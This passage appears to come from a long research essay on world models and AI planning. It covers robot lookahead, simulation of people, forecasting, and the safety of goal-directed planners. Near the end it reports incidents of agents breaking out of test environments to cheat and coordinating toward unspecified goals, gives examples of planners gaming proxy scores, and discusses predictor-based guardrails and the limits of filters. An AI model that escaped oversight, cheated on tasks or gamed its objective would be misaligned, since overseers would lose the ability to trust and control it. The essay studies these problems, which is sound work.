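| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

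Planning clearly beat Octo, but Octo was not necessarily the best policy available. A person would succeed at all of these tasks almost every time. The researchers had to try several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked.

The planner looked only one movement ahead. For the pick-and-place tasks, people gave it three photographs to work toward in turn: the object in the gripper (for four movements), near its destination (for ten) and in place (for four). Without the first two, the planner would have needed the kind of foresight that lets AlphaZero sacrifice a piece. It would have had to predict that gripping the object helps to move it later, even though gripping alone brings it no closer to its destination.

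Planning each movement took 16 seconds, so planning all 18 took nearly five minutes. NVIDIA's video model Cosmos took four minutes per movement, or more than an hour for all 18, even with a tenth as many candidates. It never completed the task.

In *WorldPlanner*, Khorrambakht, Ortiz-Haro and colleagues (2025) had a robot plan much further ahead. They recorded about four hours of a person moving a robot arm and pushing objects at random, and used the recordings to train a world model and a policy that proposes short, plausible movements. A Monte Carlo tree search combines those movements into a plan of 80 to 300 steps, or roughly 15 seconds to a minute of motion. Computing a plan takes just under five minutes on average. As the robot carries out the plan, a second planner corrects its course, taking a couple of seconds to plan each 0.4 seconds of movement.

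In 100 trials of pushing a T-shaped block to the center of a board, the tree search got the block within five centimeters 92 percent of the time. A policy trained on fewer than 100 human demonstrations did so 70 percent of the time. About half of this difference came from the score that guided the search, which was learned from videos of people completing the task. When a simple measure of distance to the target replaced that score, the search succeeded 81 percent of the time.

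These trials took place inside the learned world model, so a plan that exploited a mistake in the model would have counted as a success. Khorrambakht and colleagues found that the model's predictions stayed close to real recordings for 64 steps, but the plans were longer. They also ran the planner on the physical robot from three starting positions but did not report a success rate. The experiment shows that a tree search can produce long plans for a real robot, but not that these plans are more reliable than a policy.

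### Intermediate goals and the choice between plans

Work from 2026 has reduced the need for people to supply the intermediate goals. *PILOT* (2026) describes a system that generates images of intermediate goals, then uses a world model to plan toward each one, looking two steps ahead. On four tasks with a real robot, this system succeeded 55.0 percent of the time, compared with 13.8 percent for the policy acting without search. This is a large improvement, though the policy was weak. Planning toward the final goal alone never succeeded.

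The policy also made the search faster. On the one task where *PILOT* varied planning time, success peaked at about 10 seconds of planning when the policy supplied the starting point and at about 32 seconds when it didn't.

*Dream What I Can* (2026) searches over the intermediate goals. The system generates several possible sequences of pictures, keeps the best next step and generates new versions of the rest. On a task of arranging objects in a line, more search led to more progress. A planner that generated complete videos gained only a little from the same amount of computation, and its best result was worse than the first system's result without search. However, the search used a hand-written program to score progress, and most real-world goals have no such program.

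More options may not help without a reliable way to score them. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visual Quality*, studied a model that proposes robot movements together with pictures of their expected results. They generated 16 options for each of 48 decisions from simulated household tasks. They then tried every option from the same simulator state, which showed how well a perfect choice would do.

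Choosing at random among 16 options succeeded 68.9 percent of the time, and perfect choices would have succeeded 79.2 percent of the time. Choosing by the model's own value estimates succeeded 66.7 percent of the time, as did choosing with a separate vision-language model. In 42 of the 48 decisions, the choice made no difference because all 16 options succeeded or all 16 failed. In the other six, neither method ever picked an option that worked. Random choice would have succeeded in about one of those six, so they are too few to show that either method is worse than chance.

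A second set of 64 decisions gave a similar result. Choosing by the value estimates raised success from 50.2 to 51.6 percent, while perfect choices would have raised it to 59.4 percent. Picking options that differed more from one another didn't help, because different movements often led to the same outcome. An agent like this would benefit from more search only if it proposed better options and recognized them more reliably.

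More search can help even when scores barely help choose among the final candidates. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) reports that searching more widely and replanning more often both raised success. After a wide search, a random pick from the final candidates did about as well as the one with the best score, apparently because the search had already removed most of the bad plans. The best way to use the computation depended on the task. On a block-pushing task, one large search succeeded 67.4 percent of the time, compared with 36.1 percent for smaller searches with replanning. In a maze, the smaller searches with replanning did better, succeeding 89.6 percent of the time, compared with 77.1 percent for one large search.

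### Lookahead compared with more training

*Motus2* (2026) compared lookahead with practice in a world model, using the same robot model on two tasks that require dexterous hands:

| | Acts on its policy alone | Compares options before acting |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning with the world model | 65.0% | 67.5% |
| After it | 72.5% | 75.0% |

Training added three times as many successes as lookahead, and using both added the sum of the two gains. But each version made only 20 attempts at each task, so lookahead produced one more success in 40 attempts and training three more. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

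*WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026) also found that training the policy further helped more than lookahead, in tests on five robot tasks. Lookahead raised the average success rate by about 15 percent and helped most where the policy was weak. The planner compared only single short bursts of movement and had to finish before the robot needed its next command. World models are getting faster, and WEAVER's runs about 20 times as fast as CtrlWorld, the most accurate model of arm movements in the WorldArena tests. A faster model could let the planner compare more options or look further ahead in the same time.

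Training can also replace the search entirely. *Beyond Action Prediction* (2026) presents a network that learns to produce a plan directly, without comparing alternatives. Across four tasks at several difficulty levels, the network succeeded 86.8 percent of the time, 4.9 points more than the strongest competing method. Its lead was largest on the tasks that involved moving objects. On the hardest version of block pushing, it led by 14 points but still failed more than half the time.

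## Whether people and institutions can be simulated

Most tests of lookahead use objects such as blocks and cups, which don't respond to a plan, but larger goals depend on people, who do. A company that wants to double its sales needs customers to buy its product, suppliers to deliver on time and regulators not to intervene. A video model can show a customer walking into a shop, but not what would make that customer return. Even within a scene, Genie 4 handles interactions between several independent agents poorly.

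People may also change their behavior because of a prediction. Suppose 1,000 commuters can cross a river by bridge or tunnel, and an app publishes a forecast of how many will take the bridge. The higher the forecast, the more drivers choose the tunnel. If the number who take the bridge is 1,000 minus three quarters of the forecast, only 400 take it when the forecast is 800, but a forecast of about 571 is correct. A simulator can therefore predict people who see its forecasts if it includes their reaction to them. Even then, it fails with someone who gains by doing the opposite of what it predicts.

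Language models are a more natural starting point than video models for simulating people and institutions, because people and institutions write down so much of what they want and do.

### Text simulators of websites and software

A website is easier to predict than a person, but some actions on it, such as placing an order, are hard to undo. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces WebDreamer, an agent that predicts what an action would do before taking it. At each step, a language model suggests several actions and briefly describes how each would change the page. It then gives each predicted result a score of 1 if the task would be complete, 0.5 if the agent would be on track and 0 if it would be going wrong. The agent takes the action with the highest average score, looks at the real page and repeats the process.

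With GPT-4o making the predictions, the agent completed 37 percent of 100 tasks on live websites, compared with 26 percent without lookahead. On a second set of 104 tasks, lookahead raised the success rate from 20.2 to 25.0 percent. Most of the benefit disappeared when the model scored actions without first predicting their results, so the predictions did influence the agent's choices.

The agent did best when it looked one step ahead. Looking two or three steps ahead still beat no lookahead, but by less. The model tended to generate useful next clicks that weren't on the predicted page, so every course of action began to look promising.

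*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents a much broader text simulator from the Chinese company Alibaba. It covers seven kinds of digital environment, including command lines, phone apps and search engines. The simulator takes the session so far and the agent's next action, and predicts the text the environment would return, such as the output of a command or a description of the next screen.

The developers had another language model judge 2,170 predictions against the real results. The best version scored 58.7 out of 100, barely ahead of the general-purpose GPT-5.4 at 58.3. It scored 68.5 on software engineering but only 37.8 on search. Unlike a program's response, which follows from its code, search results depend on what people have published. Each prediction also started from the real history of a session, so the scores don't show how errors would build up over a rollout.

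Agents can still learn from such a simulator, as two tests of agents that use software tools show:

| Practice in the simulator | Tool Decathlon | MCPMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.4% | 21.5% |
| Without special instructions | 31.5% | 24.6% |
| With special instructions | 36.1% | 33.8% |

The instructions described facts hidden from the agent, such as the contents of a database, and told the simulator which errors to introduce. Practice without these instructions helped the agent little or not at all. Developers can write such instructions for a database, but nobody can describe everything that affects a rival company's next decision.

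Another agent practiced searching in invented worlds, with made-up news articles and statistics. Its score on a test of real web research rose from 34.0 to 50.3, while an agent trained with a live search engine reached 45.6. A simulator can evidently teach a skill without getting the facts right, although lookahead would still need accurate facts.

Learning to predict also improved the agent itself. After the developers trained a model only to predict what environments return, its success rate on command-line tasks rose from 33.3 to 39.6 percent. The share of correct predictions in its reasoning rose from 69.9 to 78.3 percent. This supports the view that agents don't need a separate simulator, though it also suggests that they benefit from being able to predict.

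A newer simulator, described in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026), is designed to keep long sessions consistent. It maintains a structured record of the environment's state and looks up rules reconstructed from real sessions before it answers. This suits software, which has definite states and rules, but it is less clear what a record of a person's state would contain.

### Simulating a thousand people

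People might be simulated from what they say about themselves. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. The participants also filled in surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they answered the same questions again, which showed how consistent they were.

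The researchers then gave a language model information about one participant at a time and asked it to answer as that person would. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5. These are the results on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes:

| Source of the prediction | Matches the person's answer |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
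| Simulation from demographic facts, such as age and race | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographic facts barely helped to tell people apart. The interview and survey together closed about two thirds of the gap between the accuracy of guessing the most common answer and the rate at which people repeat their own answers. Deleting 80 percent of the interview transcript lowered accuracy only to 67.1 percent, so much of the interview was unnecessary.

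In economic games, however, such as the prisoner's dilemma and a game in which one player decides how much money to share with another, the simulation based on interviews and surveys missed people's choices by an average of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and when people played again, their choices differed from their first ones by 0.21. Knowing more about a person didn't help, partly because the simulated people chose what paid best more often than real people did.

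A planner usually needs to predict choices like these more than survey answers. If it used these simulations to plan a negotiation, it would overestimate how closely people follow their financial interests. It would also need people's cooperation to get the information for simulating them. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of tests, but a competitor is unlikely to give a two-hour interview about its priorities.

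### Averages, individuals and chains of events

Some goals require predicting only how a group will respond on average, not what each person will do. A charity choosing between two appeals, for example, only needs to know which will raise more money overall. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues tested such predictions on 70 survey experiments with 105,165 American participants. They had GPT-4 simulate how a representative sample would respond to each version of the material, then compared the averages. Across 476 experimental effects, the predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real results, at least matching the accuracy of human forecasters.

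In the final version of the study, which appeared in *Nature* in 2026, the correlation remained high for experiments still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model had not simply memorized the results. But the correlation was lower for a second collection of very large experiments, and the model systematically overestimated effect sizes.

A high correlation doesn't rule out errors of that kind. If three appeals would raise donations by 1, 2 and 3 percent, but a model predicts 5, 10 and 15 percent, the correlation is perfect. A charity using the model would pick the best appeal but might spend far too much on sending it. In Park and colleagues' five experiments, predictions from the best-informed simulations had a correlation of 0.92 with the real effects, but the typical predicted effect was 4.9 times too large. Five experiments are too few to say how well these results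 would hold elsewhere.

Other researchers doubt that realistic answers are good evidence that a model can predict the effects of a change (*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, 2026). A simulated population can give a believable mix of answers and still respond wrongly when something changes. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025), a review, describes work in which models predicted many outcomes of economic field experiments but were less accurate where gender, ethnicity or social norms were involved.

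Centaur, a model introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, predicts individual choices rather than averages. It is a language model trained further on more than 10 million responses from about 60,000 people in 160 psychology tasks. Pirolli (2025) reports in *Not Even Wrong* that it outperformed the best specialized model of every task, but objects that it predicts behavior without explaining the thinking behind it. This matters less to a planner than to a psychologist, as long as the predictions hold. But explanations help people judge whether predictions will hold in new situations, such as the decisions of a minister or a chief executive, which are much more complex than laboratory tasks.

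Many plans depend on several people in sequence, which is even harder to predict. Suppose a plan works only if ten people each respond as predicted, and each prediction is right 72.8 percent of the time, the best simulation's accuracy on the social survey. If the errors are independent, all ten predictions are right only 4 percent of the time. That would rise to 10 percent for a simulation that matched people's answers as consistently as people repeat their own. When a planner needs only an average, independent errors tend to cancel out, but errors in a shared direction, such as making everyone too rational, do not.

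An agent can reduce this problem by waiting for each person's answer before approaching the next. Waiting doesn't help if the first approach reveals the plan to someone who wants to stop it.

### AI and human forecasters on world events

Forecasting tournaments test predictions about institutions more directly. Participants give probabilities for events such as elections or company results, and the organizers score the forecasts once the outcomes are known. People with exceptional records in these tournaments are called superforecasters.

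The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, compares superforecasters with AI systems on a test called ForecastBench. The test uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. Earlier in 2026, the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters led by 0.017 points, or about a year of AI progress. In July, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

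Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, disputes this in *Not So Fast*. It points out that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, mostly alone and with little updating, though they normally work in teams and revise their forecasts. The institute acknowledges that comparing the 2024 predictions with those of newer systems becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round for the fall.

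Another concern is that AI systems may copy prediction markets, where people bet on events and the prices reflect their combined judgment. Dominus (2026) checked whether ForecastBench entrants did better than the market prices they had received. As of August 11, none had reliably done better and 442 had done worse. The superforecasters hadn't reliably done better either, so this result doesn't show that they forecast better than AI. But copying prices wouldn't be enough for a planner, which often needs predictions about events nobody is betting on.

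Tournaments run by the forecasting site Metaculus avoid the outdated human baseline, because its professional forecasters and the AI systems answer the same questions. The latest results come from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. Ten professionals together beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which is well within the range of chance. For a question with a yes-or-no answer, the bot team's score is

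100 · ln(bots' probability for the actual outcome / professionals' probability)

A deficit of 0.26 points is like assigning a 49.9 percent probability to an event that happened when the professionals assigned 50. In the second quarter of 2025, the deficit was 20 points, which is like assigning 41 percent instead of 50. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He withdrew that judgment in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) after AI agents took five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest, though he now works with an AI forecasting company.

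These contests provide little evidence of how accuracy falls as the forecasting horizon lengthens. The leading ForecastBench system dates from May 10, so the July comparison could only use questions settled within about two months. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) analyzed the spring Metaculus tournament, whose questions concerned events between January and May, such as Tesla's first-quarter car deliveries. Good forecasters rely heavily on the assumption that things will stay as they are, which is safer over short periods. If a surprise that overturns a forecast has a 2 percent chance of happening each month, the forecast has a 96 percent chance of lasting two months but only a 30 percent chance of lasting five years.

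AI progress has been a notable exception to good short-term forecasting. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*). In September, OpenAI published its solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem.

Forecasts of interest-rate decisions by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, test how well AI can predict a single institution. Good Judgment, a company with an interest in the result, describes a *Financial Times* comparison covering decisions since November 2024. An AI system did about as well as the market but relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 rate cut, the superforecasters were certain it would happen, while the AI's estimate dipped below 90 percent, but this is only one decision. Good Judgment's *The Hype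 and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* argues that nobody has yet run a proper contest on harder subjects, such as geopolitics and the behavior of institutions.

### Forecasting the effect of an action

An accurate forecaster isn't necessarily a useful simulator, because most tournament questions ask only what will happen, not what a particular action would change. The difference can reverse a decision. Imagine a company that tends to cut its prices when demand is weak. Strong and weak quarters are equally common. It cuts prices in 10 percent of strong quarters and 90 percent of weak ones, with these sales:

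| Demand | Sales at the normal price | Sales after a price cut |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 100 | 110 |
| Weak | 60 | 70 |

For example, a company might sell 100 units in a strong quarter and 60 in a weak one, with a price cut always adding 10. If nine out of ten price cuts happen in weak quarters, and nine out of ten quarters without a cut are strong, sales average 74 with a cut (0.1 × 110 + 0.9 × 70) and 96 without one (0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 60). A forecaster trained on these records could correctly predict lower sales in quarters with a price cut. But a planner that treated this difference as the effect of cutting prices would reject cuts that would increase sales.

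Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?") than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on such questions. Even a correct answer may describe only what tends to accompany an event rather than what it causes, as in the price example. A forecaster can try to separate causation from correlation by accounting for other variables, such as demand, but has to know which ones matter.

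A simulation's answers are also hard to check. After a company cuts its prices, nobody can observe what would have happened at the old price. Experiments solve this for questions such as which charity appeal works better, because researchers can show each version to different people. Researchers can't test the effects of a trade war this way, because they can't impose one on some countries and spare the others for comparison.

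Researchers at the institute get around this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilizations. They can save a game, change one decision and play on from the same point many times. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) uses simulated worlds to score such forecasts, an idea that a US intelligence research program proposed in 2017. The results may show whether AI systems understand cause and effect in a complicated world, but they can't show whether the systems know enough about real governments, which can do things that no game allows.

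### Driverless cars on city streets and freeways

A self-driving car has to predict how many people will react, such as whether a cyclist will turn or another driver will give way, but usually only for the next few seconds. It can then observe what happened and adjust. Most people on the road also want to avoid a collision, which makes them easier to predict than competitors. Simulation is especially useful for driving because nobody can safely rehearse a child running into the street. Yang counts driving among the fields that already use learned world models.

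On ordinary trips, Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to a Fortune report from November. Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent, based the figure on its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. The figure doesn't isolate the benefit of lookahead, since the cars also never drive drunk or look at a phone. But it is strong evidence that a machine can act safely among people without predicting what they will do beyond the next intersection.

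According to the same report, several of the cars entered a freeway section closed for construction, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. To respond correctly, a driver had to understand why the patrol cars were there, not just predict how they would move.

On November 11, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. A model of the next few seconds of traffic can help a car avoid a collision, but it doesn't include the regulator, whose decision applied even to cars that had made no driving errors.

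## Where the goal comes from and when better planning makes it dangerous

Even if Waymo had forecast the regulator's decision perfectly, it would still have had to choose how to respond. A world model predicts what would follow from an action, but it doesn't prefer one result to another. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) compares an ideal predictor to the laws of physics, such as gravity, which pulls an apple down no matter who is sleeping under the tree.

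An agent therefore needs something besides a world model to rank the predicted results. With the same world model, one planner could try to reduce infections in a city and another could try to increase them.

Models like MuZero's are slightly less separate from the goal, because they learn only what helps to predict rewards and good moves. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Safe World Models* that such a model may leave out facts that matter for safety but not for the task. The model still has no preferences, but its designers' choice of reward limits which harms it can predict.

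### Three sources of a goal

AlphaZero's goal is the final result of the game, as defined by the rules. Its network may overrate captured pieces, for example, but a longer search reaches more finished games, which the rules score correctly. Go programs of this kind often give up territory when they are ahead, because the result depends only on winning and not on the margin.

Outside games, no rules supply a final score. Designers or users can write an objective, as a formula or a sentence, but they may leave something out. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then touched his food and his daughter. A complete list of unacceptable results could be too long to write.

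Designers can instead train a reward model, like the one that scored Dreamer 4's practice in Minecraft. For open-ended tasks, it usually learns to predict how people would rate a result. But people's ratings can reward the wrong thing. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* points out that training a chatbot to please its users leads to flattery. (LawZero is a nonprofit research group that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio co-leads.)

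A goal can also form during training without anyone choosing it. In one experiment, a program received a reward only for collecting a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When researchers moved it, the program ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. The reward was correct, but the program had learned a different goal that had always earned the same reward. Language models may also pick up goals from the people whose writing they learn to imitate.

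Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes incidents from 2026 in which agents broke out of their test environments to cheat on tasks and worked together toward goals nobody had specified. The unspecified goals suggest that something went wrong in training. Cheating could also come from taking a written objective too literally, since an agent that cheats may still get the score specified in its task.

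### A plan that scores well and is bad

Suppose a city uses an AI planner to control a disease. The planner's reward model learned from health officials' ratings of past months. In all those months, tests detected half of the infections, so months with fewer infections also had fewer recorded cases. The reward model learned to score recorded cases. The planner's world model, in contrast, is exact. These invented numbers show its predictions:

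| Plan | Infections | Share detected | Recorded cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10,000 | 50% | 5,000 |
| Run an information campaign | 9,000 | 50% | 4,500 |
| Vaccinate | 6,000 | 50% | 3,000 |
| Close half the test sites | 11,000 | 25% | 2,750 |
| Close nearly all the test sites | 14,000 | 5% | 700 |

A planner that considered only the first three plans would choose vaccination, which really is the best plan. A stronger planner that considered all five would close nearly all the test sites. Recorded cases would fall by 86 percent, but infections would rise by 40 percent.

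Every prediction here is correct, unlike when a planner exploits errors in its world model and the plan doesn't work as predicted. The fault is in the score. Recorded cases were a good measure of infections until a plan changed the amount of testing. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes an extreme version, in which an AI with the goal of reducing deadly diseases eliminates all life.

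The city could score infections instead, but officials would first have to notice the problem, and the new score might have a different flaw. Bengio and colleagues suggest having the planner consider every plausible interpretation of the goal. The old ratings fit "fewer recorded cases" and "fewer infections" equally well. If the planner weights the two interpretations equally, vaccination scores a 40 percent improvement and closing nearly all the sites scores (86 − 40)/2 = 23 percent, so the planner chooses vaccination.

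Averaging still favors closing test sites if the planner gives "fewer recorded cases" more than about 63 percent of the weight, because the large gain on that measure then outweighs the loss on the other. A stricter rule would reject any plan that is worse than doing nothing under either interpretation. That would rule out closing test sites whatever the weights, but it would also rule out good plans whenever one of the interpretations was mistaken. Neither method helps if the planner never considers the right interpretation.

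### Wrong predictions and accepted harm

A planner can cause harm because it predicted the results wrongly, or because it predicted the harm correctly and chose the plan anyway. A severe allergic reaction to the city's vaccine would be the first kind of harm if the world model had missed it. The 4,000 extra infections from closing test sites are the second kind, because the planner predicted them but its score didn't count them.

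A better world model reduces the first kind of harm but can increase the second. Suppose a less accurate model wrongly predicted that if the test sites closed, people would get tested at hospitals and the city would still detect 45 percent of infections. It would then predict 6,300 recorded cases from 14,000 infections, and the planner would choose vaccination. Correcting this mistake would lead the planner to close the sites.

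If the score properly counts the harm a plan would cause, more accurate predictions help the planner avoid it. People can also use an accurate model to check the plan. Anyone who looked at the predicted infections, rather than only the score, would see what was wrong with it.

### Robots that reach the goal dangerously

Some planners already reach their goals much more reliably than they avoid harm. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, April 2026) reports how 23 language models planned tasks for robots.

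Each task gives the model a starting situation, a goal and a list of possible actions. Some actions are dangerous only under certain conditions, such as putting a knife on a table when a child is nearby. The model is told that a child is near the table, but not that this makes the action dangerous. It can reach the goal either by putting the knife on the table or by shutting it in a drawer.

A program then steps through the plan and adds to a danger count each time the robot takes a dangerous action under the relevant condition. A plan is safe only if it reaches the goal with a count of zero. The dangers include injuries and breaches of privacy and social norms. In one task, a delivery robot has to wait rather than interrupt a church service.

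On a set of 1,044 difficult tasks, the best planner, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, failed to produce a valid plan only 0.4 percent of the time, or on about four tasks. But it produced dangerous plans on 28.3 percent, or nearly 300. The table compares it with some of the other models:

| Model | Valid and safe | Valid but dangerous | No valid plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 1.1% | 2.8% | 96.1% |
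| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 21.6% | 30.9% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 19.0% | 32.4% | 48.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 with extended reasoning | 56.3% | 43.0% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 71.3% | 28.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting | 81.0% | 18.5% | 0.5% |

The smallest model in the table rarely produces a valid plan, so it produces few valid plans that are dangerous. The larger Llama produces far more safe plans but also 11 times as many dangerous ones. Extended reasoning also increases both kinds of plan for DeepSeek. The results for Gemini and GPT-5 show that a strong planner can do better, though nearly one in five of GPT-5's valid plans is still dangerous.

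Zhang and colleagues also measured how often each model avoided danger, whether or not its plan would work. Among the 18 open-source models, a tenfold increase in size raised the share of valid plans by about 27 percentage points, but raised how often models avoided danger by only 4.5 points. The larger models completed more tasks safely mainly because more of their plans worked.

Skill at reaching a goal therefore doesn't guarantee similar skill at avoiding harm along the way. But the goals in the study were harmless, so it doesn't show that any model pursued a harmful one. Because the study checks only the plans, it also doesn't show whether a model that leaves a knife near a child failed to predict the danger or predicted it and accepted it. Researchers could test this by asking each model what would probably happen after its plan. If a model predicted an injury, the fault would lie in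 how it chose the plan.

The failure rates would probably be lower on everyday tasks, since Zhang and colleagues picked tasks that seven models had found difficult. Newer models may also do better, because the ones tested date from 2025 or earlier. But the models avoided danger less often when the researchers added irrelevant actions to some tasks, and a real home has many possible actions that are irrelevant to the task.

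### Using predictions to check actions

A planner's score may leave out harm, but a separate system could predict which actions would cause harm and block them. Bengio and colleagues at LawZero are working on such a system, called Scientist AI. Its central part, the Predictor, takes a question and returns a probability.

Two features of the training are meant to keep the Predictor from acquiring goals. First, the training data record who made each claim. The sentence "the Earth is flat" becomes "someone wrote that the Earth is flat," and the Predictor has to infer whether the claim is true. It can then learn what people want and say without imitating them. Second, the training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers, even though it can predict those effects.

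To check an action, the Predictor estimates the probability p of a particular harm with and without the action. The check in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) compares the two estimates on the log-odds scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), and blocks the action if it raises the log-odds by more than a chosen threshold. Suppose closing the test sites would raise the chance of a severe outbreak from 10 to 30 percent. The odds would rise from 1/9 to 3/7, nearly fourfold, so the log-odds would rise by about 1.35. A threshold of 0.69, which allows the odds to double, would block the plan however well it scored.

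This protects the city only if the Predictor is honest. Bengio and colleagues prove an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C · R

Here R is the largest share of Predictors that are dangerous at any level of training error, before training has favored any of them. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

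The proof doesn't show that R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require many false judgments that fit together. If a harmful plan needed 30 false judgments, and a random Predictor had a 50% chance of making each one, it would make all 30 about once in a billion times, provided the judgments were independent. If a single false belief could cause all 30, dangerous Predictors would be much more common. Bengio and colleagues also argue that C is small because training wouldn't favor dangerous Predictors if it never rewarded the effects of their answers.

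LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains that the argument covers only hidden goals in the Predictor itself, not honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents built on top of it. A guardrail of this kind could therefore block harm that a planner's objective permits, but it would miss any harm that the Predictor did not predict.

Safeguarded AI, a program of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), began with a similar idea. *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) proposed a "gatekeeper," an AI that would understand the real-world consequences of an agent's actions. The approach requires a mathematical model of the system, a specification of acceptable behavior, and a certificate, which is evidence that the behavior meets the specification. The specification might limit how much an action can raise the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. An AI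 can do the hard part, finding the certificate, and a small, trusted program can check it. But a certificate covers only what the model describes, as Kosoy pointed out about security proofs.

ARIA (2025) has since announced that the program would expand its mathematical tools instead of funding specialized AI systems to use them, because general-purpose AI was improving faster than expected. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the program's May 2026 plan, that international agreement on gatekeepers has also become less likely. The program now focuses first on cybersecurity, and software is much easier to model exactly than a city.

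### Turning a predictor into an agent

An honest and accurate Predictor would also be very useful for planning. A user could write a short program that lists possible actions, uses the Predictor to estimate how likely each one is to achieve a goal, and carries out the best one. The program would then feed the result back to the Predictor and repeat. WebDreamer already works much like this, using GPT-4o's predictions. The Predictor would have no goal and might answer every question honestly, but the whole system would pursue the goal the user typed in.

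Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their argument doesn't prevent this. Fornasiere and colleagues also accept that a language model that only predicts text "can easily be given goal-directedness" by the software around it. They would restrict access to Scientist AI, forbid questions about what a skilled agent would do, and use a second copy to block questions whose answers could cause serious harm. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* adds that technical measures won't be enough without laws and international treaties.

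Such filters are difficult to apply in practice because a planner's questions can look like ordinary forecasting. A shop owner and an agent trying to corner a market might both ask how customers would respond to ten different prices. Filters also face a theoretical limit. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that a filter can't reliably block every harmful request to a more powerful AI. A filter as capable as the agent might avoid this problem, but then it is unclear why anyone would use the untrusted agent.

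A possible answer from Fornasiere and colleagues is that checking an idea can be easier than coming up with it, so an untrusted system can propose ideas freely if a trusted one evaluates them. This works well for mathematical proofs, but it is less convincing for a plan to change a city's health policy, because the checker has to make many of the same predictions as the planner.

Even a system that only answers questions can influence events. Suppose a bank will collapse if a trusted forecaster announces a 90 percent chance of collapse, because customers will withdraw their money. If the forecaster announces a 5 percent chance, the bank will probably survive. Either forecast could turn out to be accurate, so a forecaster free to choose between them would be choosing whether the bank survives.

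Bengio and colleagues would have the Predictor estimate what would happen after each possible announcement, then use separate code to choose one. People can inspect that code, but they also have to write its rule for choosing, such as preferring the safer result, and the rule could have gaps like any other written objective.

The case for Scientist AI is about the Predictor itself, while the worry is about what people build with it, so both can be right. Even if the Predictor never develops a goal, safety still depends on who can use it and for what.

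### Limiting the planner

Designers can also restrict how far ahead an agent plans, what it can do, or whether it can act without approval.

A short planning horizon rules out slow harmful schemes, such as stealing money now to hire a tutor later, but it still allows quick ones and can rule out good plans that take time. Consider a city planner that aims to lower recorded cases and looks one month ahead. If vaccination takes three months to reduce infections, the planner will predict no benefit from it. It will close test sites instead, because that lowers the number of recorded cases within days.

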